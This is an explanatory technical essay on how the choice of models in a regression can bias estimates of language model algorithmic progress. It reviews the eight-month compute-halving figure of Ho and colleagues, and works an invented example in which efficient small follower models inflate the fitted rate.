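# How the choice of models biases regression estimates of language model algorithmic progress

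## What does a compute-halving time measure?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, on a very large body of writing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have become much larger since 2012, but methods have also improved, so a later developer can match an older model with less compute. A compute-halving time measures this improvement in methods. It is the time in which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. The most commonly quoted value is about eight months.

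### Performance and scaling laws

Holding performance fixed requires a way to measure it, and the oldest measure is loss. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability. Loss is the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 3.0 means a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as an even choice among twenty tokens. The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Researchers had tested models on those texts for many years, so old and new models could be compared.

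Benchmark scores, the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right, are closer to what users care about. But they can't go above 100%, and tests become less useful over time. One remedy is the logit, $\ln(Y/(1-Y))$ for a score $Y$, which stretches the scale near its ends, so moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 60%. Another is to infer one number from many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI does. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top in September 2026, with an ECI of 166.

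The choice between loss and benchmarks determines which improvements count. After pre-training, the main stage of text prediction, developers train models further to follow instructions or reason at length. This post-training greatly raises benchmark scores but does little to improve perplexity, and Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded it.

A scaling law relates performance to the size of the training run while the recipe stays the same. Ho and colleagues start from a form that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

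$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The constant $E$ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the two fractions are the errors that come from a finite model and finite data. Training compute is roughly $6ND$. The fractions shrink as powers of $N$ and $D$, so each further cut in loss of the same size takes more compute than the last. For a composite such as the ECI, analysts usually assume instead that every order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) of compute adds the same number of points, called the compute slope.

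### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress shifts this curve, so that models reach the same loss or score with less compute. The name is a little misleading, because most measurements cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly to include data, architecture and distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model).

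The cleanest measurement of a compute-halving time comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used public code to train a series of later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Even this measurement depends on the accuracy target. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its training had stopped there.

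Hernandez and Brown also wanted to compare what the largest AI experiments could do in 2012 and in 2018. They used effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. The efficiency gain is the compute that scaled-up 2012 models would need to match the capabilities of 2018 models, divided by the compute the 2018 models used. Scaling up allows more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The largest runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy had grown 25-fold, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper. It is speculative because they measured the 25-fold gain at a 2012 level of accuracy, while the definition concerns the capabilities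 of 2018.

### Units

Authors state the same rate as a factor a year, as OOM a year or as a halving time. If the compute needed falls by a factor $F$ each year, then

$$r = \log_{10} F \ \text{OOM a year}, \qquad T = \frac{12 \log_{10} 2}{r} \approx \frac{3.6}{r}\ \text{months}.$$

For 3 times a year, $r$ is 0.48 and the halving time is about 7.6 months.

| Factor a year | OOM a year | Halving time (months) |
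|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 12.0 |
| 2.8 | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| 3.2 | 0.50 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 1.78 | 2.0 |

Small differences in the annual rate of progress compound. Over five years, a 3-fold yearly reduction in compute comes to about 240-fold, and a 4-fold yearly reduction to about 1,000-fold. The average also depends on whether one averages halving times or rates. If compute halves every 2 months at one capability level and every 12 months at another, the mean halving time is 7 months, but the mean rate in OOM per year corresponds to a halving time of 3.4 months.

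### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. It can be observed in released models, using each one's release date, score and estimated training compute, though the compute estimates are often unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025.

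Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods would raise the best capability if compute stayed fixed. To measure what three years of new methods are worth at the scale of today's largest models, someone would have to train the three-year-old recipe at that scale. Nobody has done this, and no developer has a reason to pay for it. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that we cannot tell from data on existing models how a tenfold larger GPT-4, built with the techniques of its day, would have performed. Hernandez and Brown first considered defining effective compute by what an elite team in 2012 could have achieved with a huge budget, but gave this up because it could not be observed. The closest experiment they could think of was to have clever physicists and mathematicians with no knowledge of modern methods work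 on the problems, which would be very expensive.

The usual substitute is to extrapolate. Ho gives an example at a modest scale, where both models exist. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. To convert that gap in scores into a factor of compute, Ho uses other GPT models to estimate how fast scores rise with compute, and gets 2 to 5 times a year. At the frontier, the extrapolation has to go past the largest model anyone has trained with the old recipe.

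Catch-up progress can be much faster than frontier progress. For example, Ho points out that if the largest runs so far used $10^{25}$ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for capabilities those runs already have but does not let another run of $10^{25}$ FLOP go beyond them. Frontier progress can also be faster than catch-up progress. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody tried this, so comparisons of later models with the earlier models they match miss the gain. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown thought their factor of 25 was probably too low.

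### What a regression on compute and date does

An analyst can fix a capability level and draw a line through the successively cheaper models that reach it. A regression uses all the models at once. In its simplest form it fits

$$S = a + k \log_{10} C + b\,t + \text{error},$$

where $S$ is a model's score, $C$ its training compute and $t$ its release date. The coefficient $k$ is the compute slope, and $b$ is the number of points gained each year at fixed compute. Their ratio, $r = b/k$, is the rate of algorithmic progress in OOM a year. With 10 points per OOM and 5 points a year, $r$ is 0.5, which is 3.2 times a year or a halving time of 7.2 months. Because the answer is a ratio, a slope that is too low inflates it.

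The regression can separate $k$ from $b$ only if compute and date vary independently across the models. Suppose every model lay on one trend, with compute growing by 1 OOM a year and scores by 15 points a year. Then $k = 10$ points per OOM and $b = 5$ points a year would fit perfectly. So would $k = 5$ and $b = 10$, which implies that the compute needed for a given score falls a hundredfold every year, and so would $k = 15$ and $b = 0$, which implies no algorithmic progress. The data would determine only the sum $k + b$. Separating the two requires models off the trend, and since the largest run at any date marks the upper edge of the data, these are mostly smaller models from later years. The fitted rate therefore depends heavily on what made those particular models good.

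Gundlach and colleagues show with real data how holding a variable fixed can change an estimate, though their variable is the cost of running models rather than training compute. They regressed scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, first on date alone and then on both date and the cost of running the benchmark. With cost held fixed, the yearly improvement was about half as large. The rest of the improvement accompanied higher spending on each run.

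A regression of this form uses release date as a stand-in for the quality of a model's recipe, so it treats all models released on the same day as equally well made, apart from random error. Ho made this assumption in his 2024 paper and now calls it "clearly false".

### Similar rates for different quantities

Because halving time is a convenient unit, figures for quite different things end up side by side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists three that appear to confirm one another independently. Epoch's halving time is 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 at a gain of about fourfold a year, which halves compute every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues' threefold gain a year halves it about every 7½ months.

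| Source | Quoted rate | What gets cheaper | Performance held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | halving in about 8 months | pre-training compute | perplexity on standard texts |
| Amodei | about 4 times a year | cost of training | score on a task such as coding |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3 times a year | price of running a model, net of hardware | benchmark score |

Only the top row of the table matches the definition of a compute-halving time, and Byrnes doubts that even that figure is a good measure of new ideas. He uses *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, to argue that some old innovations help more at larger scale, so growth in compute can look like progress in methods. A commenter on his essay replied that a sample with many dates and many scales should in principle separate the two effects, but acknowledged that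 date and compute are so strongly correlated in Epoch's data that the results are very noisy.

Amodei measures progress in money. A twofold "compute multiplier" lets a developer spend \$5 million to reach a coding score that used to cost \$10 million, and he includes gains from running a model more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then engineers its way back to 60%. The company may count the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in methods, but anyone who also counts the new chips has already included it. Byrnes is guessing about what Amodei counts, and says he has never trained a language model. The objection still holds for any estimate in dollars that someone later multiplies by growth in compute.

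The figure from Gundlach and colleagues is for inference, which means running a finished model. They tracked the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best trade-off of price and score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then kept only open-weight models, which have thinner profit margins because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year. Byrnes accepts this number and credits most of it to distillation. One commenter objected that distillation is a single invention and should give a single jump. Byrnes answered that the teacher models keep improving, so a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer teacher may equal a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one. That seems right for a fixed score, and it means the figure measures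 catch-up progress in the cost of use, which need not track the cost of training.

The same slippage affects "effective compute". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement without new hardware. Tadepalli's effective compute is inference compute multiplied by efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of his uncertainty about the outcome, and he finds that existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. He takes the rate largely from published estimates, including Ho and colleagues' figure for training.

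## How was the eight-month estimate obtained, and from which models?

The eight-month figure comes from a regression on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, added terms for the publication date, and fitted the result to perplexities on standard texts. They released a preprint in March 2024 and a revised version at NeurIPS later that year. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, but the revision changed most of the underlying numbers, and the estimate from the preferred regression model fell from 8.4 months to 6.1.

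### A scaling law with dates

Ho and colleagues assume that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. They define effective parameters and effective data as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date in years and $Y_0$ a reference date. If $\beta'$ is 0.9, for example, a token of training data is worth about 2.5 times as much as it was a year earlier. With these quantities in place of $N$ and $D$, the error that comes from a finite model is

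$$A\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}\,N^{-\alpha_{\text{param}}}.$$

The error from finite data has the same form, with $B$, $D$, $\beta_{\text{data}}$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$, and the loss is the floor $E$ plus both errors.

The exponents $\alpha_{\text{param}}$ and $\beta_{\text{data}}$ describe how fast each error shrinks with more resources. The date coefficients $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ describe how fast it shrinks with time when resources stay fixed. Dividing a date coefficient by its exponent converts a year of progress into an equivalent growth in resources, so $\alpha' = \alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha_{\text{param}}$ and $\beta' = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta_{\text{data}}$. This is the ratio $b/k$ of the simple regression on compute and date, worked out separately for parameters and for data. The times in which effective parameters and effective data double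 are then

$$T_N = \frac{\alpha_{\text{param}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2, \qquad T_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{data}}}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2.$$

Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the other two growth rates. Doubling times are the inverse of growth rates, which gives

$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}.$$

In the preprint, the exponent for parameters is 0.068 and the date coefficient is 0.004, so effective parameters take almost 12 years to double. For data, the exponent is 0.040 and the date coefficient is 0.036, so effective data double in about 9 months, and the data term accounts for nearly all the estimated progress. Together, the two terms imply that effective compute doubles in about 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report.

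The constants $A$ and $B$, the exponents or the rates of progress in the equation could differ between test texts, and better methods could change the exponents instead of multiplying the inputs. The team tried 15 structures, each with six strengths of regularization (a penalty that keeps coefficients small), for about 90 fits. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out each model in turn, fits the equation to the rest and predicts the one left out. The preferred structure has a separate $A$ and $B$ for each of three test texts (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank) but a single rate of progress for all of them. It also sets the floor $E$ to zero, because the data are too weak to estimate it. A structure with a separate rate for each text predicted equally well, but the team preferred the one that gives a single answer.

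Including date terms improves the predictions. In the preprint, the scaling law without them has a mean squared error of at least 0.063 on held-out models, compared with 0.049 for the preferred structure. An error of 0.049 still means that a typical prediction misses the loss by about 0.22. The team estimates that a year of progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, or about 0.1 in loss, so a typical model lies about two years of progress away from the fitted curve. With a couple of hundred models, much of this scatter averages out, but only if the errors are unrelated to the models' dates and sizes.

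Ho and colleagues also tried the simplest regression, of loss on total compute and date. It gave halving times of one to five months because the fitted exponent on compute was almost zero, at 0.004. They rejected this regression because using only total compute implies that a model with one parameter and $10^{24}$ tokens of data would do as well as one with $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{12}$ tokens. Real models are never that lopsided, but the ratio of parameters to tokens in the sample does vary over five orders of magnitude.

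Ho and colleagues also rejected the compute-only regression because it predicted held-out models far worse than any other structure, with an error of 0.72 in the preprint. They repeat this judgement in the published paper, but the errors listed there no longer support it. After the data corrections, the compute-only regression has an error of 0.055, which is worse than the preferred structure's 0.047 but better than the 0.057 and 0.063 of the two scaling laws without dates. The remaining argument against the compute-only form is that it treats parameters and data implausibly. This is a good argument, but the choice of structure greatly affects the estimate.

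### The models in the sample

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. A model needed a perplexity per token, a publication date, a parameter count and a training dataset size to be included in the fit, and about 231 had all four.

They also limited how many models any one paper could contribute. They included additional models from a paper only if these used a different benchmark, differed drastically in size or used significantly different algorithms. From papers with ten or more models, they favoured those with the lowest perplexity in their category and left out minor variations. For the main fit, they then kept at most three models per paper, which removed a few dozen more. Without such a limit, the paper on Meta's OPT models would have supplied 14.

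Some kinds of model are missing on purpose:

- models that retrieve text from a store while predicting
- compressed or pruned models
- designs that came out of an automated architecture search
- distilled models
- cache models, which reuse recently seen words

The stated reason is that these methods probably scale differently and can change the best balance between parameters and data. Leaving out distilled models affects comparisons with later work because it removes the followers that borrow most directly from a larger model. A sample that includes them should give a faster rate of progress even if nothing else differs. The data can still include followers that copy a published recipe without distillation.

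Most of the models are small compared with commercial systems. About 80% of those with known training compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. In the same paper, Ho and colleagues put the frontier of the time at $10^{25}$ FLOP, a thousand times the top of that range. The fit therefore mostly describes how research models improved, and applying it to the largest runs is an extrapolation.

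The sample contains 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, appeared in 2017, and data from before then are sparse. Comparing early years with late ones therefore means, in large part, comparing recurrent networks with transformers.

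A constant yearly rate then spreads one large step over the whole period. To measure the step, the team multiplied the loss by an extra factor for transformers, which lowered it by 4.6%. They converted this reduction into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a new method. At $10^{25}$ FLOP the transformer's gain is 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale this is about a fifth of all the progress they estimate, or nearly two years of progress. The published version raises the gain to 9.6.

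To test whether progress had sped up or slowed down, Ho and colleagues let its rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They call the test underpowered, so it can't rule out a moderate speed-up or slowdown.

### Two versions of the result

The preprint's preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or falls by a factor of 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3). The intervals come from 100 bootstrap rounds, each of which refits the equation to a random sample of the models, with repeats allowed.

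For the published version, the team reviewed the data a second time and fixed the errors they found, which lowered the preferred estimate to 6.1 months. They also changed how they combine structures. The preprint pooled the ten best pairs of structure and regularization strength, so one structure could count several times. The published version counts each structure once, at its best strength, to represent the disagreement between structures more fairly. This pool has a median of 7.5 months and a 90% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months.

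The abstract of the published paper reports this pooled result, rounded to 8 months with an interval of 2 to 22. "Eight months" refers to the preferred equation in the preprint, but to an average over many equations in the published paper. The new interval is very wide, from a 1.4-fold gain a year (a halving time of 22.5 months) to a gain of more than 100-fold (1.7 months). Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the fast end, which they report for transparency.

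The table compares the preprint and the published paper, with intervals in brackets. All intervals are 95% in the preprint and 90% in the published paper, except that the published paper also uses 95% in the four rows on tokens seen.

| Variant | Preprint (months) | Published (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several structures pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
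| Tokens seen, unknown counts dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, unknown counts set to one pass | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown counts dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown counts set to one pass | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |
| Non-transformers only | 8.8 (−30.6 to 34.8) | interval only (−11.7 to 8.0) |
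| Correlation within papers | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |
| Irreducible loss included | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Vocabulary size included | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |

### Choices about the sample that move the result

The rows on tokens seen concern what counts as training data. A developer can train on the same text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. A model trained for ten epochs on a million tokens has a dataset size of one million but has seen ten million tokens. The preferred fit uses dataset size for $D$, which is convenient, but $6ND$ gives the actual number of operations only if $D$ counts the tokens seen. Some papers report between 100 and 1,000 epochs, and for those models the preferred fit understates the compute by the same factor.

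Counting tokens seen requires the number of epochs, which was missing for about 90 models. When Ho and colleagues dropped those models, the halving time was 3.5 months, or roughly an 11-fold gain a year. When they kept them and assumed a single epoch for each, it was 9.1 months, or 2.5-fold a year. Both fits use the same equation and definition of data, and differ only in whether they include those models.

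Guessing that a model made one pass over its training data can bias the estimated rate of progress. If the model really made 50 passes, it appears to have reached its loss on a fiftieth of the tokens it saw. If many such models are old, early methods look too efficient and progress looks too slow. That would explain the preprint's pattern but not the corrected data in the published version, where the guess shortens the halving time from 3.0 months to 1.7 and the interval includes negative values. Ho and colleagues suspect that assuming one pass is a poor choice. They also note that repeated passes bring diminishing returns, which Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found to set in strongly after about four epochs. Allowing for this gives median halving times between 3.4 and 9.2 months across the two versions. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues called the variants "broadly consistent with each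 other". In the published version, they say that the variants overlap substantially but are "highly noisy".

Fitting the non-transformers alone checks whether the arrival of the transformer produced the whole trend. In the preprint the median barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8. A negative halving time means that the compute needed for a given loss went up over time. Halving time is an awkward scale here because it is the inverse of a rate, so it goes to infinity as the rate of progress falls to zero and comes back from minus infinity when the rate turns negative. The interval means that the 127 non-transformers are too few and too noisy to show whether their methods were improving at all, so the agreement between 8.8 and 8.4 months is no evidence that progress was steady before the transformer.

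### Checks that moved it little

Changes to the equation affected the estimate much less, at least in the preprint. One concern was that models from the same paper share methods, data and evaluation habits, so they are not independent evidence. The team capped the number of models per paper, and also ran a fit that kept all the models and estimated the correlation between errors within a paper. That correlation was about 0.45, and the halving time was 8.1 months.

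The team also tested the effect of leaving out the floor, and a fit that included $E$ gave 8.8 months. A fit with a term for vocabulary size, which differs between the test texts and affects perplexity, gave 8.0. The formula for $T_C$ does not account for whether a developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and data, so the team also calculated how much the loss falls when compute doubles under the best division, and then how long better methods take to produce the same fall. This gave 8.6 months. Pooling the ten best specifications gave 7.8.

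All these medians lie within 0.6 months of the preferred estimate, which supports the claim that, for this sample, the answer doesn't depend much on the exact form of the equation. They are less reassuring about the sample itself, because correcting errors in the data moved the preferred estimate by 2.3 months, more than any of these changes to the equation had. In the published version, the correction for models from the same paper also has a larger effect, lowering the estimate from 6.1 months to 4.5.

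None of the fits corrects for the fact that perplexity also depends on tokenization, context length and how a paper prepared its test text. As a cruder check, Ho and colleagues directly compared models that match GPT-2, Gopher or Megatron-LM, and found halving times of 6 to 15 months.

### The fitted compute slope

The team estimates that loss in their sample falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. This is close to the exponent of −0.048 in an earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), but far from the values of around −0.3 in the law by Hoffmann and colleagues, which supplies the form of the team's equation. Doubling compute reduces the loss by about 3% with an exponent of −0.05, and reduces the part of the loss above its irreducible minimum by about 19% with an exponent of −0.3.

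These exponents are less contradictory than they look, because the fitted law has no floor. Take a law $L = E + K C^{-\gamma}$. A 1% increase in compute lowers the total loss by

$$\gamma\,\frac{L-E}{L}\ \text{percent}.$$

If the part above the floor is a sixth of the total, a $\gamma$ of 0.3 gives the same local slope as an exponent of 0.05 with no floor. Over a limited range of compute, the two laws can follow nearly the same curve.

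Ho and colleagues' main explanation is the limited range of their data. Most of their models lie between about $10^{18}$ or $10^{19}$ FLOP and $10^{22}$ FLOP, where the published laws have similar slopes. Outside that range, the laws diverge strongly. Ho and colleagues put little weight on the missing floor because adding one left the exponents nearly the same. But that fit put the floor at about zero, which is implausible because a language model can't predict real text without error. The check is weak evidence about both the exponents and the floor, since the data can't pin down either.

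A fitted slope that is too shallow inflates the estimated rate of progress for two reasons. The rate is calculated by dividing by the slope, so a smaller slope gives a higher rate. Later models also tend to be larger, so a shallow slope attributes more of the improvement to the date. Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the known scaling laws disagree about the slope, and the sample has few models in that range to settle the question.

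### Compute and methods grew together

Neither date coefficient in the preprint is significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The interval for the parameter term runs from −0.058 to 0.032, and the one for the data term from −0.002 to 0.080. The halving time is still significant because a resample of the data that gives a high value for one coefficient tends to give a low value for the other, so their combined effect on compute usually stays positive. The sum of the two coefficients was above zero in 95.2% of 1,000 resamples.

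One would expect this if developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset together. The regression can then detect that methods improved, but it cannot separate better use of parameters from better use of data. The preprint's near 12-year doubling time for effective parameters therefore does not show how quickly the use of parameters improved. In the published version, the parameter coefficient is slightly below zero, which would mean that models used their parameters a little less well each year.

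The same difficulty arises between compute and date, and it affects the headline estimate. Ho and colleagues note as a limitation that better methods and larger scale arrived at the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Epoch AI, whose researchers made up most of the team, adds that progress on the question will be hard without "substantially more and better data". As in the simple regression, the estimate depends on models that depart from the trend, chiefly small ones from later years, and therefore on whether the collectors happened to include them.

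The team divided credit for the improvement in perplexity between scale and methods using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. Scaling up compute and data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for the remaining 5% to 40%. If the fit assigns too much of the trend to the date, it also assigns too much credit to methods.

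### The 22,000-fold gain

Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues calculate that better pre-training methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. They estimate that the compute used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

No pair of models in the dataset reaches the same perplexity with compute differing by a factor of 22,000, or even of 10,000. The paper argues that this is unsurprising, because hardly anyone trained language models on very large amounts of compute in the early years, so there are no old high-compute models for newer ones to match with far less. That explains the missing observation, but the 22,000-fold figure still has no direct support. The figure is also very uncertain. If the compute needed halved every 22.5 months, the slow end of the published interval, the gain over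 nine years would be only about 28-fold. If it halved every 1.7 months, the fast end, the gain would be about $10^{19}$, which is absurd.

A constant rate might not compound in this way because some improvements, such as a particular tokenizer or choice of training settings, stop helping as models grow, while others help only at large scale. LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers when training compute is small. Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that all modern methods together would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues later measured a total gain of only about 7.9-fold at around $10^{15}$ FLOP, far less training compute than most models in Ho's sample used.

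The fit is also weak evidence about the years after 2023. Its equation assumes dense transformers, in which every parameter is used in every prediction, and Ho and colleagues warn that later designs may follow other scaling laws. They list reasons progress might slow, such as researchers having already found the easy improvements, and reasons it might speed up, such as more investment, without choosing between them. Applying the eight-month estimate to 2026 assumes that methods kept improving at the same pace, and that a rate estimated mostly from runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP also holds for runs more than a thousand times larger.

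## How do small, efficient followers change the fitted rate?

The models that let a regression separate compute from date are mostly small ones from later years. Many are followers, models that reach a capability a larger model has already shown. Their developers can copy the larger model's recipe or train on its outputs. If followers are better made than frontier runs of the same date, a regression with no measure of quality will fit too low a compute slope and too high a yearly gain. Both errors inflate the estimated rate of progress, which is the yearly gain divided by the slope.

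### The bias in algebra

Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of training compute and $t$ the release date in years. Apart from a constant, a model's score is

$$S = a\,x + c\,t + u.$$

Here $a$ is the true compute slope and $c$ is the true yearly gain at fixed compute. They correspond to $k$ and $b$ in the simple regression above. The new term $u$ is latent algorithmic quality, meaning how good a model's training recipe is beyond what compute and date predict.

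Suppose that frontier compute grows by $g$ OOM a year, so that the trend is $x = g\,t$. Suppose also that quality falls by $k$ points for each OOM by which a model exceeds the trend, and rises by $k$ points for each OOM by which it falls short. Then $u = -k(x - g\,t)$, and substituting gives

$$S = (a-k)\,x + (c+k\,g)\,t.$$

A pooled fit, one regression on frontier models and followers together, returns $a-k$ as the compute slope and $c+kg$ as the yearly gain. The fitted rate of progress is

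$$r_{\text{fit}} = \frac{c+k\,g}{a-k},$$

while the true rate is $r = c/a$. Rearranging gives a form that is easier to read:

$$r_{\text{fit}} + g = \frac{a}{a-k}\,(r+g).$$

The sum $r+g$ is the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier, and the pooled fit multiplies it by $a/(a-k)$. The fit still matches the frontier's scores, because $(a-k)g + (c+kg)$ equals $ag + c$ for any $k$. Its forecast of next year's best score would therefore be accurate if compute kept growing at the same pace, but it would misestimate how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing.

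### Five invented models

In this example, $a = 10$ points per OOM, $c = 5$ points a year, $g = 0.6$ OOM a year and $k = 5$ points per OOM. The growth rate $g$ is realistic, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues) uses an estimate that the compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 OOM. The table gives compute relative to the first model.

| Model | Compute ($x$) | Year ($t$) | Quality ($u$) | Score |
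|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Frontier | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Frontier | 1.2 | 2 | 0 | 42 |
| Follower | −0.4 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Follower | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 37 |

Each follower uses a tenth of the compute of the frontier model released in the same year. The equation $S = 20 + 5x + 8t$ fits all five models exactly, so the pooled fit gives a rate of 8/5, or 1.6 OOM a year. This is a 40-fold gain a year, with a halving time of 2.3 months. The true rate of frontier progress in this example is 0.5 OOM a year, a 3.2-fold gain with a halving time of 7.2 months.

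The three frontier models lie on a single trend, so a regression on them alone cannot separate the effect of compute from that of date. Any compute slope $a'$ and yearly gain $c'$ with $0.6a' + c' = 11$ fit them perfectly, including the true values of 10 and 5 and the fitted values of 5 and 8. The followers determine which pair the regression picks. In both years the follower has one OOM less compute than the frontier model and scores five points less, so the fitted slope is 5, and either follower alone would have given the same result.

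The usual statistical checks can't detect this error. The residuals are zero, and if an analyst leaves out any one of the five models, the other four predict its score exactly.

Catch-up progress in this example is real, and it is also faster than frontier progress. The year-1 frontier model scored 31. A developer using the followers' recipe a year later, with the same five points of extra quality, would need $x = -0.4$ to match it, a tenth of the compute. Half of that 1 OOM saving comes from a year of ordinary progress and half from the advantage over the frontier recipe, which the developer gains only once. A year later still, the total saving would be 1.5 OOM, an average of 5.6-fold a year. Over longer periods, the average falls towards 3.2-fold.

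The fitted 40-fold gain is larger than this because the fit extends the pattern to even smaller models. The fit implies that a model with a fortieth of the compute could also score 31 in year 2. That model would lie 2.2 OOM below the trend, and its recipe would have to add 11 points.

The fitted rate also depends on which small models the collectors include. With only the efficient followers, it is 40-fold a year. If years 1 and 2 each also include a small model with the same compute as the follower but an ordinary recipe ($u = 0$), scoring 21 and 32, the compute slope becomes 7.5, the yearly gain 6.5, and the fitted rate 7.4-fold a year. With only the ordinary small models, the fit gives the correct rate of 3.2-fold a year.

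### When better recipes attract more compute

Quality might instead rise with compute. A developer with an unusually good recipe may find it easier to justify a large run, and an academic group with a small budget may have less time to tune its methods. With $k = -5$, the two followers in the example would score 16 and 27. The fitted compute slope would then be 15 and the yearly gain in score 2, which implies a 1.4-fold efficiency gain a year and a halving time of 27 months.

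| $k$ (points per OOM) | Fitted compute slope | Fitted yearly gain | Factor a year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 27 |
| −2 | 12 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.0 | 40 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.8 | 79,000 | 0.7 |

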